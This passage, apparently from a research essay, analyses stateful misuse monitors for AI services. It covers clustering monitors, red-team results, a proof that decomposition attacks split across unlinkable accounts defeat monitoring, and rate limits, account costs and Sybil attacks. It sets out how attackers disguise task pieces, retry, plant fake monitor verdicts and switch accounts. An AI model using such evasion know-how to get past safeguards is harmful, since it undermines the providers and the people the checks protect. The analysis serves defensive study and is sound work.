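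Comparing each new request with all *N* stored requests would take on the order of *dN* operations, and regrouping everything from scratch would take on the order of *dN*². With a million stored requests in 10,000 clusters, the monitor makes 10,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor alone, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

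This makes it possible to refuse a request during an attack, as premise 4 requires. Anthropic's Clio instead regroups stored conversations periodically, which Brown and colleagues consider too slow and expensive for live decisions.

### Tests with 10 and 100 times as much harmless traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that spread an agent's work over many accounts, because they knew of none in the research literature. A supervising model received the whole task and gave pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering work, to other agents that each had a fresh context. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must get past a practice system's security to find a hidden piece of text.

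The supervisor, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard puzzles on its own. It solved 37% when it could give disguised pieces of the work to ten GPT-5.2 agents, and 40% when the pieces weren't disguised. But with 20 agents, the success rate fell to 20%. The samples are small, but they suggest that an attacker can't keep dividing a task into ever more innocent pieces and still expect to reassemble the results.

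An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks carried out in a single conversation, but at the same settings it caught only about 20% of those split across separate accounts. Splitting an attack also let the attacker take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected it.

For the main test, Brown and colleagues mixed these attacks into records of coding agents and web chats. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. In the larger setting, 272 attacking conversations might be hidden among 27,200 harmless ones. Both the ordinary monitor and the one with clusters used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. In the table, recall is again the share of campaigns caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations flagged.

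| Harmless conversations per attacking one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for remembering across episodes. To catch 85% of campaigns, the ordinary monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that used clusters. Clusters helped less when the defender wanted fewer interruptions. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, they raised recall by about 11 percentage points, and a third of the campaigns still went undetected.

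The monitor with clusters also caught attacks sooner. Brown and colleagues counted how many harmful turns an attacker completed before the first refusal, and scored a missed campaign at its full length. In the larger setting, at the 99th percentile, the count fell by about 30%, from 37.2 turns to 25.4. But an attacker who can complete 25 harmful turns may already have what he wants. As with TwinGate, a campaign counts as caught even if the attacker keeps the answers he got before the first refusal.

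A false-positive rate of 4.30% would be hard to tolerate. If the company's 400 employees have 10,000 harmless sessions a month, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in 430 of them. At a rate of 1.47%, it would do so in 147. Even at the lower rate, a provider with a million conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. Most services would also see far fewer than one attack for every 100 harmless conversations, so an even larger share of their alarms would be false.

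Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of remembering narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures in the table don't show this clearly, because the two settings use different false-positive rates. But we would expect it, since more traffic brings more harmless requests that resemble an attack and happen to score high. Nobody has published results for this monitor at close to the traffic volume of a large provider.

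The traffic was also simulated. The same software wrote all the distributed attacks, so their pieces may resemble one another more than those of a human team would. The harmless conversations came mostly from collections of programming and web-browsing tasks. On a real service, thousands of students independently practice on capture-the-flag puzzles, and their requests could end up in one cluster and look just like a campaign. The experiment's rules required the monitor to refuse such puzzles, so the test can't show whether it would distinguish a class of students from an attacker with many accounts.

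### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people, including co-authors of the study, then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor, a practice called red-teaming. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. They could see every suspicion score and which cluster each request had joined, and they could reset the monitor's memory whenever they liked. A real attacker would have none of these advantages, so this was a hard test of the monitor.

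The first of the two weaknesses was that attackers could spread related requests over several neighbouring clusters by changing file names or vocabulary. Clusters then built up enough evidence for a review too late or not at all. In the final version, the monitor links each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one.

The second weakness hurt honest users because ambiguous requests that had looked suspicious stayed in a cluster's memory too long, making later harmless requests on the same subject more likely to be refused. In response, Brown and colleagues removed duplicates and used only the highest-scoring requests as evidence. That should stop one ambiguous request from counting many times, but it doesn't make old evidence expire. The security engineer who has one ambiguous session a week would still add evidence against herself, which in a shared store could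 also count against her colleagues.

The red-teamers also tried to deceive the second language model by planting false approvals and fake monitor verdicts in their requests. A store that keeps raw text exposes the model to this kind of deception. Brown and colleagues had instructed the model to treat all of that text as untrusted, but the monitor still caught the attempt in only 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

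In the exercise, the monitor was unexpectedly useful against ordinary jailbreaks, in which the attacker asks for the whole task under a pretext such as code review. The red-teamers kept reusing variations of whatever had nearly worked, even after they switched to a new user name. The monitor grouped these variations, so the second model could compare several versions of a trick instead of seeing a single odd request.

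The measurements support this explanation. The monitor refused harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, for both jailbreaks and distributed attacks. More text within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. This is the best evidence so far that remembering across sessions helps against probing itself, not only against decomposition. It also fits the results of the Gray Swan competition, where one participant's 63 successful attacks followed a single template.

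It is unclear how well the result carries over to live traffic. Six people working on a fixed set of puzzles for two months will repeat themselves more than strangers with different aims. They also had little reason to vary their wording more than they needed to succeed, while an attacker who knows about the clusters has a strong reason to do so. After the red-teaming, the designers fixed the weaknesses the six had found, but a new attacker may find others, as happened with Blacklight.

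A provider could make such an attacker's work harder by also using the evidence that Anthropic's investigators used. Two requests with moderately similar purposes become more suspicious if the accounts behind them also share a payment card or send traffic with the same timing pattern. The attacker would then have to vary wording, payment methods and timing all at once. Brown and colleagues' monitor uses none of these signals, so their results may underestimate what a provider could do with its own data. But the signals can have innocent explanations, since employees of one company often share a network address and a payment card, and may well ask about the same things.

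Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces, or who has a strong enough jailbreak, can still complete part of a task. Clustering works only because requests that serve the same goal tend to have something in common. If an attacker removes everything that connects the requests, better clustering can't recover the connection. Sun and colleagues make this precise with a proof.

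## The limits of memory when accounts cannot be linked

The proof by Sun and colleagues is the strongest objection to premise 3. It concerns an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, sends them from accounts that cannot be linked, and combines the answers on his own computer. Against this attacker, even a monitor that remembers everything must either let most attacks succeed or refuse many of the honest users who ask for the same things.

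The proof applies to the attack that Sun and colleagues study, in which the monitor has no good reason to refuse any single request. It doesn't cover every kind of probing. Monday's email about the payroll file, for example, is harmful in itself, so a monitor can refuse it and look for variations of it on Tuesday.

### Who sends the requests and who gets the answers

A service can often tell that several requests came from the same user, for example because they share an account or a network address. Sun and colleagues call these requests a linkable group. They use the term access coalition for a person or team that can pool all the answers it receives. The service can observe the groups but not the coalitions.

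The groups of accounts that a monitor can link often don't match the coalitions using them. The reseller account that Anthropic investigated was one linkable group with more than a dozen coalitions behind it. An attacker with 20 unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over 20 groups, so a monitor that adds up evidence by account would miss him.

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an experiment with this problem. Several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about her availability on one weekday, and an adversary collected the replies to reconstruct her calendar for the week. A separate record for each student would have contained only one ordinary question. The professor's agent gave out her availability and named the events on her calendar in every run. The reconstruction failed only when the students' agents made mistakes passing on or recording the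 replies.

The idea is older than AI agents. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) compares it to a problem in data privacy, where censoring individual answers failed to protect people because others could combine the uncensored answers.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a chatbot provider's log contains questions from three accounts: one about ageing wiring on Monday, one about overloaded circuits on Tuesday, and one about the heat in electrical cables on Wednesday. The questions could come from three apprentice electricians, or from one man with three accounts who wants to burn down his house for the insurance money. The wording, times and accounts would be identical in both cases, which would differ only in what happens to the answers afterwards.

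A monitor that receives the same input will make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three questions, the arsonist gets everything he needs. If it blocks one, it stops him but refuses an apprentice in the other world.

A more capable model can't solve this by reading the log more carefully. Sun and colleagues prove that anything the service computes from the log, including embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores and draft answers, is also the same in both worlds. The service needs information from outside the log, such as proof of who owns the accounts.

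One of the two worlds can still be more likely than the other, even though their logs are identical. If almost nobody except arsonists asked about overloaded circuits, the provider could block that question and inconvenience hardly anyone. The inconvenience to honest people therefore depends on how many of them ask for the same pieces of information.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

To calculate that cost, Sun and colleagues give the defender every advantage except knowing who combines the answers. It has the complete log and unlimited computing power. It also knows exactly which requests the service can link and which piece of a harmful task each request provides. They then make four assumptions:

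1. The attacker chooses his requests and accounts in advance and tries once for each piece.
2. He needs every piece and can't get any of them another way.
3. Honest users ask for the same pieces, and nothing in the log makes one of these matching requests more likely than another to be the attacker's.
4. Each request provides a piece of only one task.

The lowest attack success rate (ASR) that the defender can guarantee for every protected task is then

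ASR = max{0, 1 − *B*/*D*}.

*B* is the number of matching honest requests that the defender is willing to block, on average, during one attack campaign. *D* is the number of honest requests for the piece of each task that honest users request least often, added up over all the tasks.

For the arsonist's task, suppose honest users send 30 questions about wiring, 12 about overloaded circuits and 20 about cables. *D* is 12, because blocking all the questions about overloaded circuits stops him while blocking the fewest honest questions. If the provider is willing to block only three honest questions on average, it can block that topic in a quarter of campaigns, chosen secretly and at random. The arsonist then succeeds 75% of the time.

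No cleverer rule would do better. The arsonist's question is equally likely to be any of the 13 about overloaded circuits, so a rule that blocks it 25% of the time also blocks an average of three of the 12 honest ones, which is the full allowance. Blocking one of the other topics would stop more honest questions.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 matching honest requests, for which *D* is 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore require blocking 17.5% of the matching honest requests. If a defender could block only 1% of them, or about 114, attacks would still succeed 94% of the time. The percentage that must be blocked falls somewhat when different tasks have pieces in common, since blocking one piece can then stop several attacks. When 80% of the pieces overlapped, stopping every attack required blocking 13.4% of the matching honest requests.

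### Why familiar customers make defence cheap

These drawbacks apply if every honest request comes from an account new to the service. If all the honest requests for a piece instead come from one established customer, the service can block the first request for that piece from any unfamiliar account, including an attacker's new one, and allow later requests from the customer it now recognises.

The service blocks one honest first request for each of the 91 tasks. To stop every attack, it now blocks 91 of the 11,393 matching honest requests, or 0.8%, instead of 17.5%. The text of the requests is the same in both cases, so the whole reduction comes from knowing which accounts belong to regular customers.

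Real services probably fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues generated 800 random ways of dividing the honest requests into groups and allowed the defender to block 1% of them. The median attack success rate was 80%, but the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. The company with the email agent may be near the favourable end, because its suppliers write from the same addresses for years. A chatbot that anyone can join with a new email address is likely to be closer to the unfavourable end.

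### Why retries undo the advantage

Blocking only the first request from an unfamiliar account uses little of the allowance for refusals, but an attacker can get past the block by asking again. The service could keep refusing unfamiliar accounts, but honest newcomers also ask again, and each refusal uses up more of the allowance.

Let *R* be the largest number of attempts that anyone makes for one piece, and let *β* be the share of matching honest requests that the service blocks, counting retries. The remaining symbol, *d*, is similar to *D* but uses shares instead of counts. Call one honest user's effort to get one piece a job, however many times he has to ask. For each task, take the piece with the smallest share of all honest jobs. Adding these shares over the tasks gives *d*. If the attacker's retries also look just like honest ones, the lowest attack success rate is

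ASR = max{0, 1 − *β*/(*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*))}.

For the median grouping, *d* is 0.0506. With *β* = 1% and one attempt, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80%. With 16 attempts, *R* − (*R* − 1)*β* is 15.85, so the formula gives 1 − 0.01/(15.85 × 0.0506), or 98.75%. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of attempts, and for the case where all honest requests come from established customers.

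| Attempts per piece | Median grouping (*d* = 0.0506) | Established customers (*d* = 0.00799) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 74.8% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 92.1% |

How bad this is for the defender depends on how we count harm to honest users. To stop an attacker who tries 16 times, the service has to refuse him 16 times. It also has to refuse each honest user with the same kind of job 16 times, and *β* counts each refusal separately. A fixed allowance of refusals therefore covers only about a sixteenth as many people as it would if each were refused once.

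Sun and colleagues also give the formula for a service that counts each honest job once, and only if every attempt fails. If *f* is the share of honest jobs that fail in this way,

ASR = max{0, 1 − *f*/*d*}.

The attack success rate no longer depends on the number of attempts. If the service lets 1% of honest jobs fail, attacks succeed 80% of the time for the median grouping and never for established customers. An honest user who gets 16 refusals has lost more than one who gets a single refusal, but probably not 16 times as much, so part of the rise from 80% to 98.75% comes from counting every refusal as an equal loss.

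Both formulas assume that the defender recognises the same piece in any wording. A real monitor sometimes won't, and an attacker can keep rewording the piece until the monitor misses it.

### What a refusal tells each side

Database researchers have long known that a refusal can reveal information. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes a database that refuses any question whose answer would reveal someone's private number. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and learns that it is 15. He then asks for the largest, and the database refuses. The answer would have revealed an individual number only if all three were 5, so he can infer from the refusal that they are.

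One way to keep a database's refusals from leaking information is to base them only on the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the data behind the new answer. The user could then have predicted the refusal, so he learns nothing about the data from it. This doesn't help a monitor, because an attacker who can predict its refusals already knows what will pass.

An attacker can learn to predict them by trying different wordings, times of day and types of account, and noting which requests get through. Let *r*ᵢ be the chance that his best way of asking for piece *i* passes. If he has *R* independent attempts for each piece, his chance of getting all of them is

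∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)ᴿ],

where ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all the pieces. With three pieces and a 50% chance for each, he succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 82% of the time with four.

Sun and colleagues tested a simple learner that used only these allow-or-block answers. It used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best. Over 3,072 simulated settings, the learner's median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always asked in the same way. An attacker who knew every pass rate from the start reached 99.8%.

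However, this test assumes that the service is reset to the same clean state before every attempt. The learner can practise as much as it likes without making the monitor more suspicious, which a stateful monitor should prevent. The 99.4% is therefore good evidence that an attacker can learn from bare refusals, but weak evidence that this would work against a monitor that remembers the practice attempts.

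*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers using only information about whether each query had been flagged. But the researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they note that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. They recommend monitoring batches of requests as well as single ones.

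An attacker can tell at once whether he got what he wanted, but the monitor's refusals provide no comparable feedback. When the monitor blocks a question about overloaded circuits, the user's next move doesn't show whether he is an arsonist or an apprentice electrician, because either might rephrase the question, open another account or give up. Telling them apart would require later evidence about who was asking.

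### Ten policies and two caps on false blocks

To find out how existing methods compare with the theoretical limit, Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran the resulting code only in a sandbox. They kept a task if it met three conditions:

- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
- The attacker's own model, with its refusals removed, couldn't complete the task alone.
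- The attacker's model could split the task into requests that a commercial service answered one at a time, and the answers combined into a program that passed automatic tests.

The main dataset has 91 of these tasks, which together need 365 pieces of code. For each piece, language models wrote at least ten versions of the request with an innocent background. The researchers kept a version only if the resulting code passed the same tests as the attacker's, which left the 11,393 matching honest requests. They added ordinary requests on unrelated subjects, including 720,000 real chatbot messages for the final test.

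They then kept the log fixed and varied which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising his writing style. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matching honest requests and at most 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

Of the ten policies, one had no defence, eight were detectors, and one was a privileged policy that knew which piece each request provided. The table shows seven of the ten policies, with one attempt per piece. The researchers set the thresholds on separate tasks, so some detectors exceeded the 1% cap in the final test.

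| Policy | Attack success | Matching honest requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model judging a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Word-pattern detector | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Comparison with examples of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
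| Exact knowledge of pieces, one record of all traffic | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

No policy both stopped a useful share of attacks and stayed within the caps. The privileged policy stopped every attack by blocking any request that would complete a task, but this blocking went far over the caps. It blocked more than the theoretical minimum because it had to decide on each request before later ones arrived. When the policy kept a separate record for each account, an attacker who used a new account for each request succeeded every time.

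Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for pieces of a harmful task from ordinary requests with an AUC of at least 0.969, but the detectors couldn't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones for the same piece. On further tasks that the researchers hadn't used for training or tuning, the detectors blocked the attacker's requests a median of 1.03 times as often as the matching honest ones, across 1,381 threshold settings.

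Retries removed nearly all the protection that detectors gave. In a setup deliberately favourable to detectors, the word-pattern detector held attack success to 9% on the first attempt, and the comparison with known pieces stopped every attack. After one retry, attack success was about 99% for both. On the further set of tasks, which had the largest number of honest requests, every acceptable policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% on the second.

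### How much the experiment can tell us

The detectors' poor results are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the eight used the same small language model, with 2 billion parameters, and read only the first 400 characters of a request. The matching honest requests began with a long background text, and in 2,488 of the 2,491 used for the main test, these detectors read only that text and never reached the request itself. The adapted TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request, though it still had no usable threshold after the researchers fixed this. A provider with a current model and enough computing power would recognise the pieces much better.

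Better recognition wouldn't remove the main obstacle, however, because the privileged policy recognised every piece perfectly and still had to block 22.3% of the matching honest requests. A stronger objection is that Sun and colleagues chose the number of matching honest requests. With only one per attacker request, the judge with a running summary held attack success to 40% on the first attempt and 84% after five, but no acceptable policy offered useful protection when there were about 12. We don't know which ratio is closer to normal traffic, because no public dataset shows who combines answers from a chatbot.

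A provider could also measure false blocks as a share of all harmless traffic. In one traffic mixture, where only 0.061% of harmless requests matched a piece of an attack, the privileged policy stopped every attack and wrongly blocked 0.0155% of harmless requests. In another mixture, where about 5% matched, it wrongly blocked 1.3%.

Sun and colleagues prefer to count only matching requests, because adding unrelated traffic makes any policy look less disruptive without making it better at identifying attackers. That is reasonable, but a provider also has to consider the block rate across all requests. If the policy blocks 155 requests in a million, few customers will notice. But the blocks fall on the same kinds of people, such as security engineers, who would have about a quarter of their relevant requests refused.

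The attacks were also short, at about 3.5 requests each when nothing blocked them. Three or four unconnected requests give a monitor very little to compare. The campaigns Anthropic has reported involved far more activity, and their operators reused prompts, payment methods and infrastructure. An attacker who needs only one small program may well meet the proof's assumptions, but an organisation that needs millions of answers will find it much harder to avoid leaving a pattern.

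### Why other monitors did better

The same lead author, Bowen Sun, had published TwinGate four months earlier. It performed well even against an attacker who kept retrying, which seems to contradict the proof. The results differ mostly because the harmless requests in the TwinGate tests served other goals, so a new request that resembled a stored piece of an attack was probably part of an attack. When honest users ask for the same pieces as attackers, a close match in the store is just as likely to be another honest user's request.

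Brown and colleagues likewise hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. Their monitor relies on the pieces of an attack having something in common, so their result is compatible with the proof, which applies when nothing connects the pieces.

Monitoring is easier when the monitor can read the whole interaction. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on complete records of an agent's work, including its tool calls. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks. But all of them were poor at raising the alarm at the right time, after the agent's first harmful commitment and before it completed the task.

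| Study | How the monitor links requests | Harmless traffic in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | All steps are in one record | Harmless versions of the agent's tasks | AUC of 0.95, but poorly timed alarms |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | By the apparent purpose of the text | Requests serving other goals | Over 76% of harmful goals caught, under 0.2% false blocks |
| Brown and colleagues | By similar content across accounts | Ordinary coding and browsing | 65.8% of campaigns caught, 1.47% false positives |
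| Sun, Zhao and colleagues | By account and content, with nothing linking the attacker's accounts | Honest requests for the same pieces | Almost no protection within the caps |

Which of these results applies to a provider's service depends on how often honest customers ask for the rarest piece of an attack. The provider could estimate this from its logs, because attackers are so uncommon that nearly all requests for a given piece will come from honest customers. If the rarest piece gets almost no requests, blocking it would affect few honest customers. If it gets thousands from new accounts every day, the provider is close to the worst case in the proof.

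### What gets around the proof

The proof no longer applies if the service has reliable evidence about who is behind its accounts. Identity checks could link an attacker's accounts and make regular customers easier to recognise. But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) warns that every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts. An attacker could pay other people to register with their own identities, and the service would then trace his requests to them.

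A service can also make it harder to open new accounts or try repeatedly. This matters because limiting *R* in the retry formula keeps the attacker near the top of the table. Later evidence, such as a victim's report, would give the monitor some of the feedback that its own refusals can't provide.

Another option is to reveal less in each answer. The professor's agent could confirm whether a proposed meeting time is free without naming the other events on her calendar. An adversary could still compile a timetable of her free hours, but he wouldn't learn whom she was meeting or why. But this also makes the agent less useful to a colleague who has a good reason to ask what she is doing.

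Finally, the service can control what happens to the answers. The proof assumes that the attacker combines them somewhere the service can't observe, which is easy with text or code because he can copy it to his own computer. But however the outsider divides up his instructions, the last step, transferring the payroll file, has to go through the company's own software, where a monitor can block it without knowing who sent the earlier emails.

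## Rate limits and the cost of another attempt

Premise 4 is that the defender can act on its records in time and without too many false alarms. The simplest way to act is a rate limit, which caps how many times someone can do something in a given period. A rate limit is stateful, but it only has to count requests, so it can work even when nobody can tell which ones are attacks.

### Two ways to count

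According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's API, through which other software reaches its models, uses a token bucket algorithm. The tokens here are permits, not units of text. Each customer's bucket refills steadily up to a maximum, and each request takes out one permit.

Suppose the company with the email agent applies this to messages to outside addresses. Each employee's bucket holds five permits and gains one every ten minutes.

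| Time | Permits available | What the agent tries to send | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | Five emails, all allowed | 0 |
| 9:04 | 0.4 | One email, refused | 0.4 |
| 9:10 | 1 | One email, allowed | 0 |
| 9:40 | 3 | Two emails, both allowed | 1 |
| 10:40 | 5 | Nothing | 5 |

The bucket gains six permits in the last hour, but it can't hold more than five. For each employee, the software has to store only the number of permits left and the time of the last update. A bucket that can hold *b* permits and gains *r* per hour allows at most *b* + *rt* emails in *t* hours, which here means 11 in one hour and 149 in a day.

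A sliding window counts events over a fixed period ending now. With a limit of five emails an hour, an agent that sent them at 9:00, 9:20, 9:40, 9:50 and 9:55 can't send another until 10:00, when the first is an hour old. This limit is exact, but the software has to store the time of every email that still counts. A counter that restarts on the hour would need less storage but would allow five emails at 9:59 and five more at 10:00.

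Providers' rate limits are far too high to stop probing. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a maximum of up to 5,000 requests and a million tokens per minute on several GPT-6 models for a customer who has bought $5 of credit. If each attempt used 5,000 tokens and had a 1% chance of success, an attacker could take just a minute and a half to make the 300 attempts needed for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

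### What to count, and against whom

A defender can set much lower limits if it counts something rarer than requests.

| What the defender counts | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | Someone floods the service | Busy honest users reach the cap before a careful attacker does |
| Refusals | Someone keeps trying after the monitor blocks him | People who rephrase after a mistaken refusal also reach the cap |
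| Sensitive tool calls, such as emails to outside addresses | The monitor doesn't recognise the attack | One email is enough to send the payroll file |
| Attempts against one target, such as the payroll file | The attempts come from many accounts or senders | The payroll department uses the file all the time |

The defender also has to decide how to group attempts when counting them. An attacker can reset a per-account count by opening another account. Counting by payment card links accounts that share a card, but honest colleagues may share one too. Anthropic and OpenAI both set their rate limits by organisation, so an attacker can't raise his limit by adding users to his organisation.

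The drawback is that everyone in the organisation shares the same allowance. OpenAI counts failed requests towards it, so one agent that keeps repeating a failed request can hold up all the others. OpenAI also advises developers to set limits for individual users, and to cut off or manually review anyone who exceeds them. Anthropic lets customers give each workspace, a subdivision of their account, a limit below the organisation's.

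An attacker who plants emails can get around a per-sender limit by using a new address, so the company could set one shared limit for all senders it has never dealt with. If mail from these senders could prompt at most five sensitive actions a day without human approval, an attacker with a thousand addresses would still get only five. The attacker could use up the limit and delay a genuine new supplier, but only until someone approved the supplier's request.

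### What another account is worth to an attacker

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and, independently, a 5% chance of raising a flag, and the defender closes the account after a flagged attempt. An account then lasts 20 attempts on average. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker succeeds before he loses the account. He either succeeds on the first attempt, or fails without raising a flag and is back where he started, so

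*q* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 × *q*,

which gives *q* = 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. With ten accounts used one after another, his chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, or about 84%.

More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and raises a flag with probability *f*, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds needs 1 + *f*(1 − *s*)/*s* accounts on average.

| Success per attempt | Flags per attempt | One account | Ten accounts | Accounts needed on average |
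|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% | 6 |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 18% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 18% | 51 |

Making flags ten times as likely raises the number of accounts an attacker needs by about as much as making success ten times less likely. So the sceptic who would rather spend the money on a better single verdict has a point, because the two investments are worth about the same here and a better verdict also works against someone who tries only once.

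Either way, the result depends on the price of an account. At $100 each, the attacker in the last two rows has to spend about $5,000. At 30 cents each, he spends $15, and the defender gains very little from its records.

Real prices may be close to the lower figure. Many services text a code to check that each new account has a working phone number. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) covers a University of Cambridge study of companies that sell throwaway numbers for this purpose, typically for less than 30 US cents each. The university now tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. Anthropic rejects a phone number already used to verify another Claude account, but an attacker can buy a new one at that price.

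The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic on a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. Phone numbers for all of them would cost about $6,000 at 30 cents each, though payment cards and other checks would add to that. Networks like this also spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so a count kept on one platform would miss part of it.

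### Why one person can have many identities

One way to make another attempt harder would be to require every new account to pass a test that takes some effort. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur explained why this is difficult. He studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central server, and called one participant posing as many a "Sybil attack". He argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that large networks can't meet.

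His proofs apply to a system that, for example, makes each newcomer solve a computing puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 1,000 times that computer's resources can pass as 1,000 newcomers at once. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can create any number of identities, because the same machine can solve one puzzle after another. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help. If *q* members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets *q* false identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes.

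An AI provider is in a better position than these networks, because it can act as the central authority and demand proof of identity. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for making sure each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

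Douceur described one test that can keep tying up an attacker's resources. The network makes each identity store a large amount of data and repeatedly requests parts of it, so the attacker can't reuse the space for another identity. A refundable deposit on each AI account could tie up an attacker's money in the same way. Deposits of $100 on 20,000 accounts would tie up $2 million for as long as the accounts stayed open. An honest customer would put down only $100, although that could still exclude some students and hobbyists.

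### Payments, waiting times and identity checks

Providers already give established customers more capacity. OpenAI raises its limits once a customer has bought $100 of credit, and again at $500. Google's second paid tier requires $100 in spending and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. New organisations on Anthropic's API may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud protection. Customers can't leave this tier by making a deposit, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, because the company assigns tiers automatically.

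Waiting times delay an attacker who has just lost an account, unless he opened spare accounts a month earlier. Purchase requirements cost him less than they seem to, since he can spend the credit on his attempts. But tiers mostly limit volume, so they make it harder to collect millions of Claude's answers, as the distillation campaigns did. An attacker who needs 300 attempts can stay in the lowest tier.

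Identity checks make it even harder to try again. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a check that requires a physical government ID, and sometimes a selfie, to use certain features and models. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. When OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, which users may face when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks.

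A banned attacker who needs a verified account has to buy or borrow someone else's identity. That costs more than a phone number, but nobody has published good figures on how much more for AI services. Identity checks also don't prevent attacks on models that people can use without verification.

### Responses short of a ban

Closing an account after one flag would also harm many honest people. An employee who makes 20 requests per working day makes about 400 a month. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, she has a 33% chance of losing her account within a month. If the company waits for three flags, her chance falls to 0.8%. But the attacker in the first row of the table then has a 42% chance of success with one account, the same as with three accounts that each close after one flag.

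The defender therefore needs responses mild enough to use on the first flag, such as slowing the user down. Suppose the first refusal brings a wait of one minute and each further refusal doubles it. An honest person with two refusals waits three minutes in total. An attacker has to wait a total of eight and a half hours before his tenth attempt and 23 days before his sixteenth. But by using ten accounts in parallel, he can make 100 attempts in the same eight and a half hours. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, he has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

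OpenAI's mildest response to a user it suspects is a delay. It may hold back the answer while it runs more checks, then either release the whole answer or stop the request. It blocks a user's identifier when it's highly confident of a violation.

Between these steps, a defender can ask for proof of identity, remove some of the agent's tools or have a person review the case. Removing tools is often the best early response for an agent, because the user can continue most of their work. For agents that do sensitive security work, OpenAI recommends that developers check each tool call against what the customer has authorised, pause doubtful calls for human approval, and block them if no reviewer is available.

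Human review is slow and expensive, so it has to be rare. Suppose the company receives 8,000 harmless requests a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, someone spends 80 minutes a day on false alarms. A provider with a thousand times as much traffic would need about 170 people working eight-hour days. That provider would have to reserve human review for users with several flags or for the most dangerous subjects.

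### Should the defender say what it has noticed?

An attacker who loses his account right after an attempt learns which attempt was flagged. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the defender could wait for a random number of further queries before closing the account. The attacker then can't be sure which attempt was flagged, so he learns less that he can use on his next account.

But the delay also gives the attacker more attempts. In the example, ten further attempts after the flag would raise his chance of success per account from 17% to 25%. The defender can avoid most of this risk by keeping the account open but holding any sensitive action for review. An attacker who expects a file to arrive will eventually notice that it hasn't, though he may not know whether the agent refused or the monitor stopped it.

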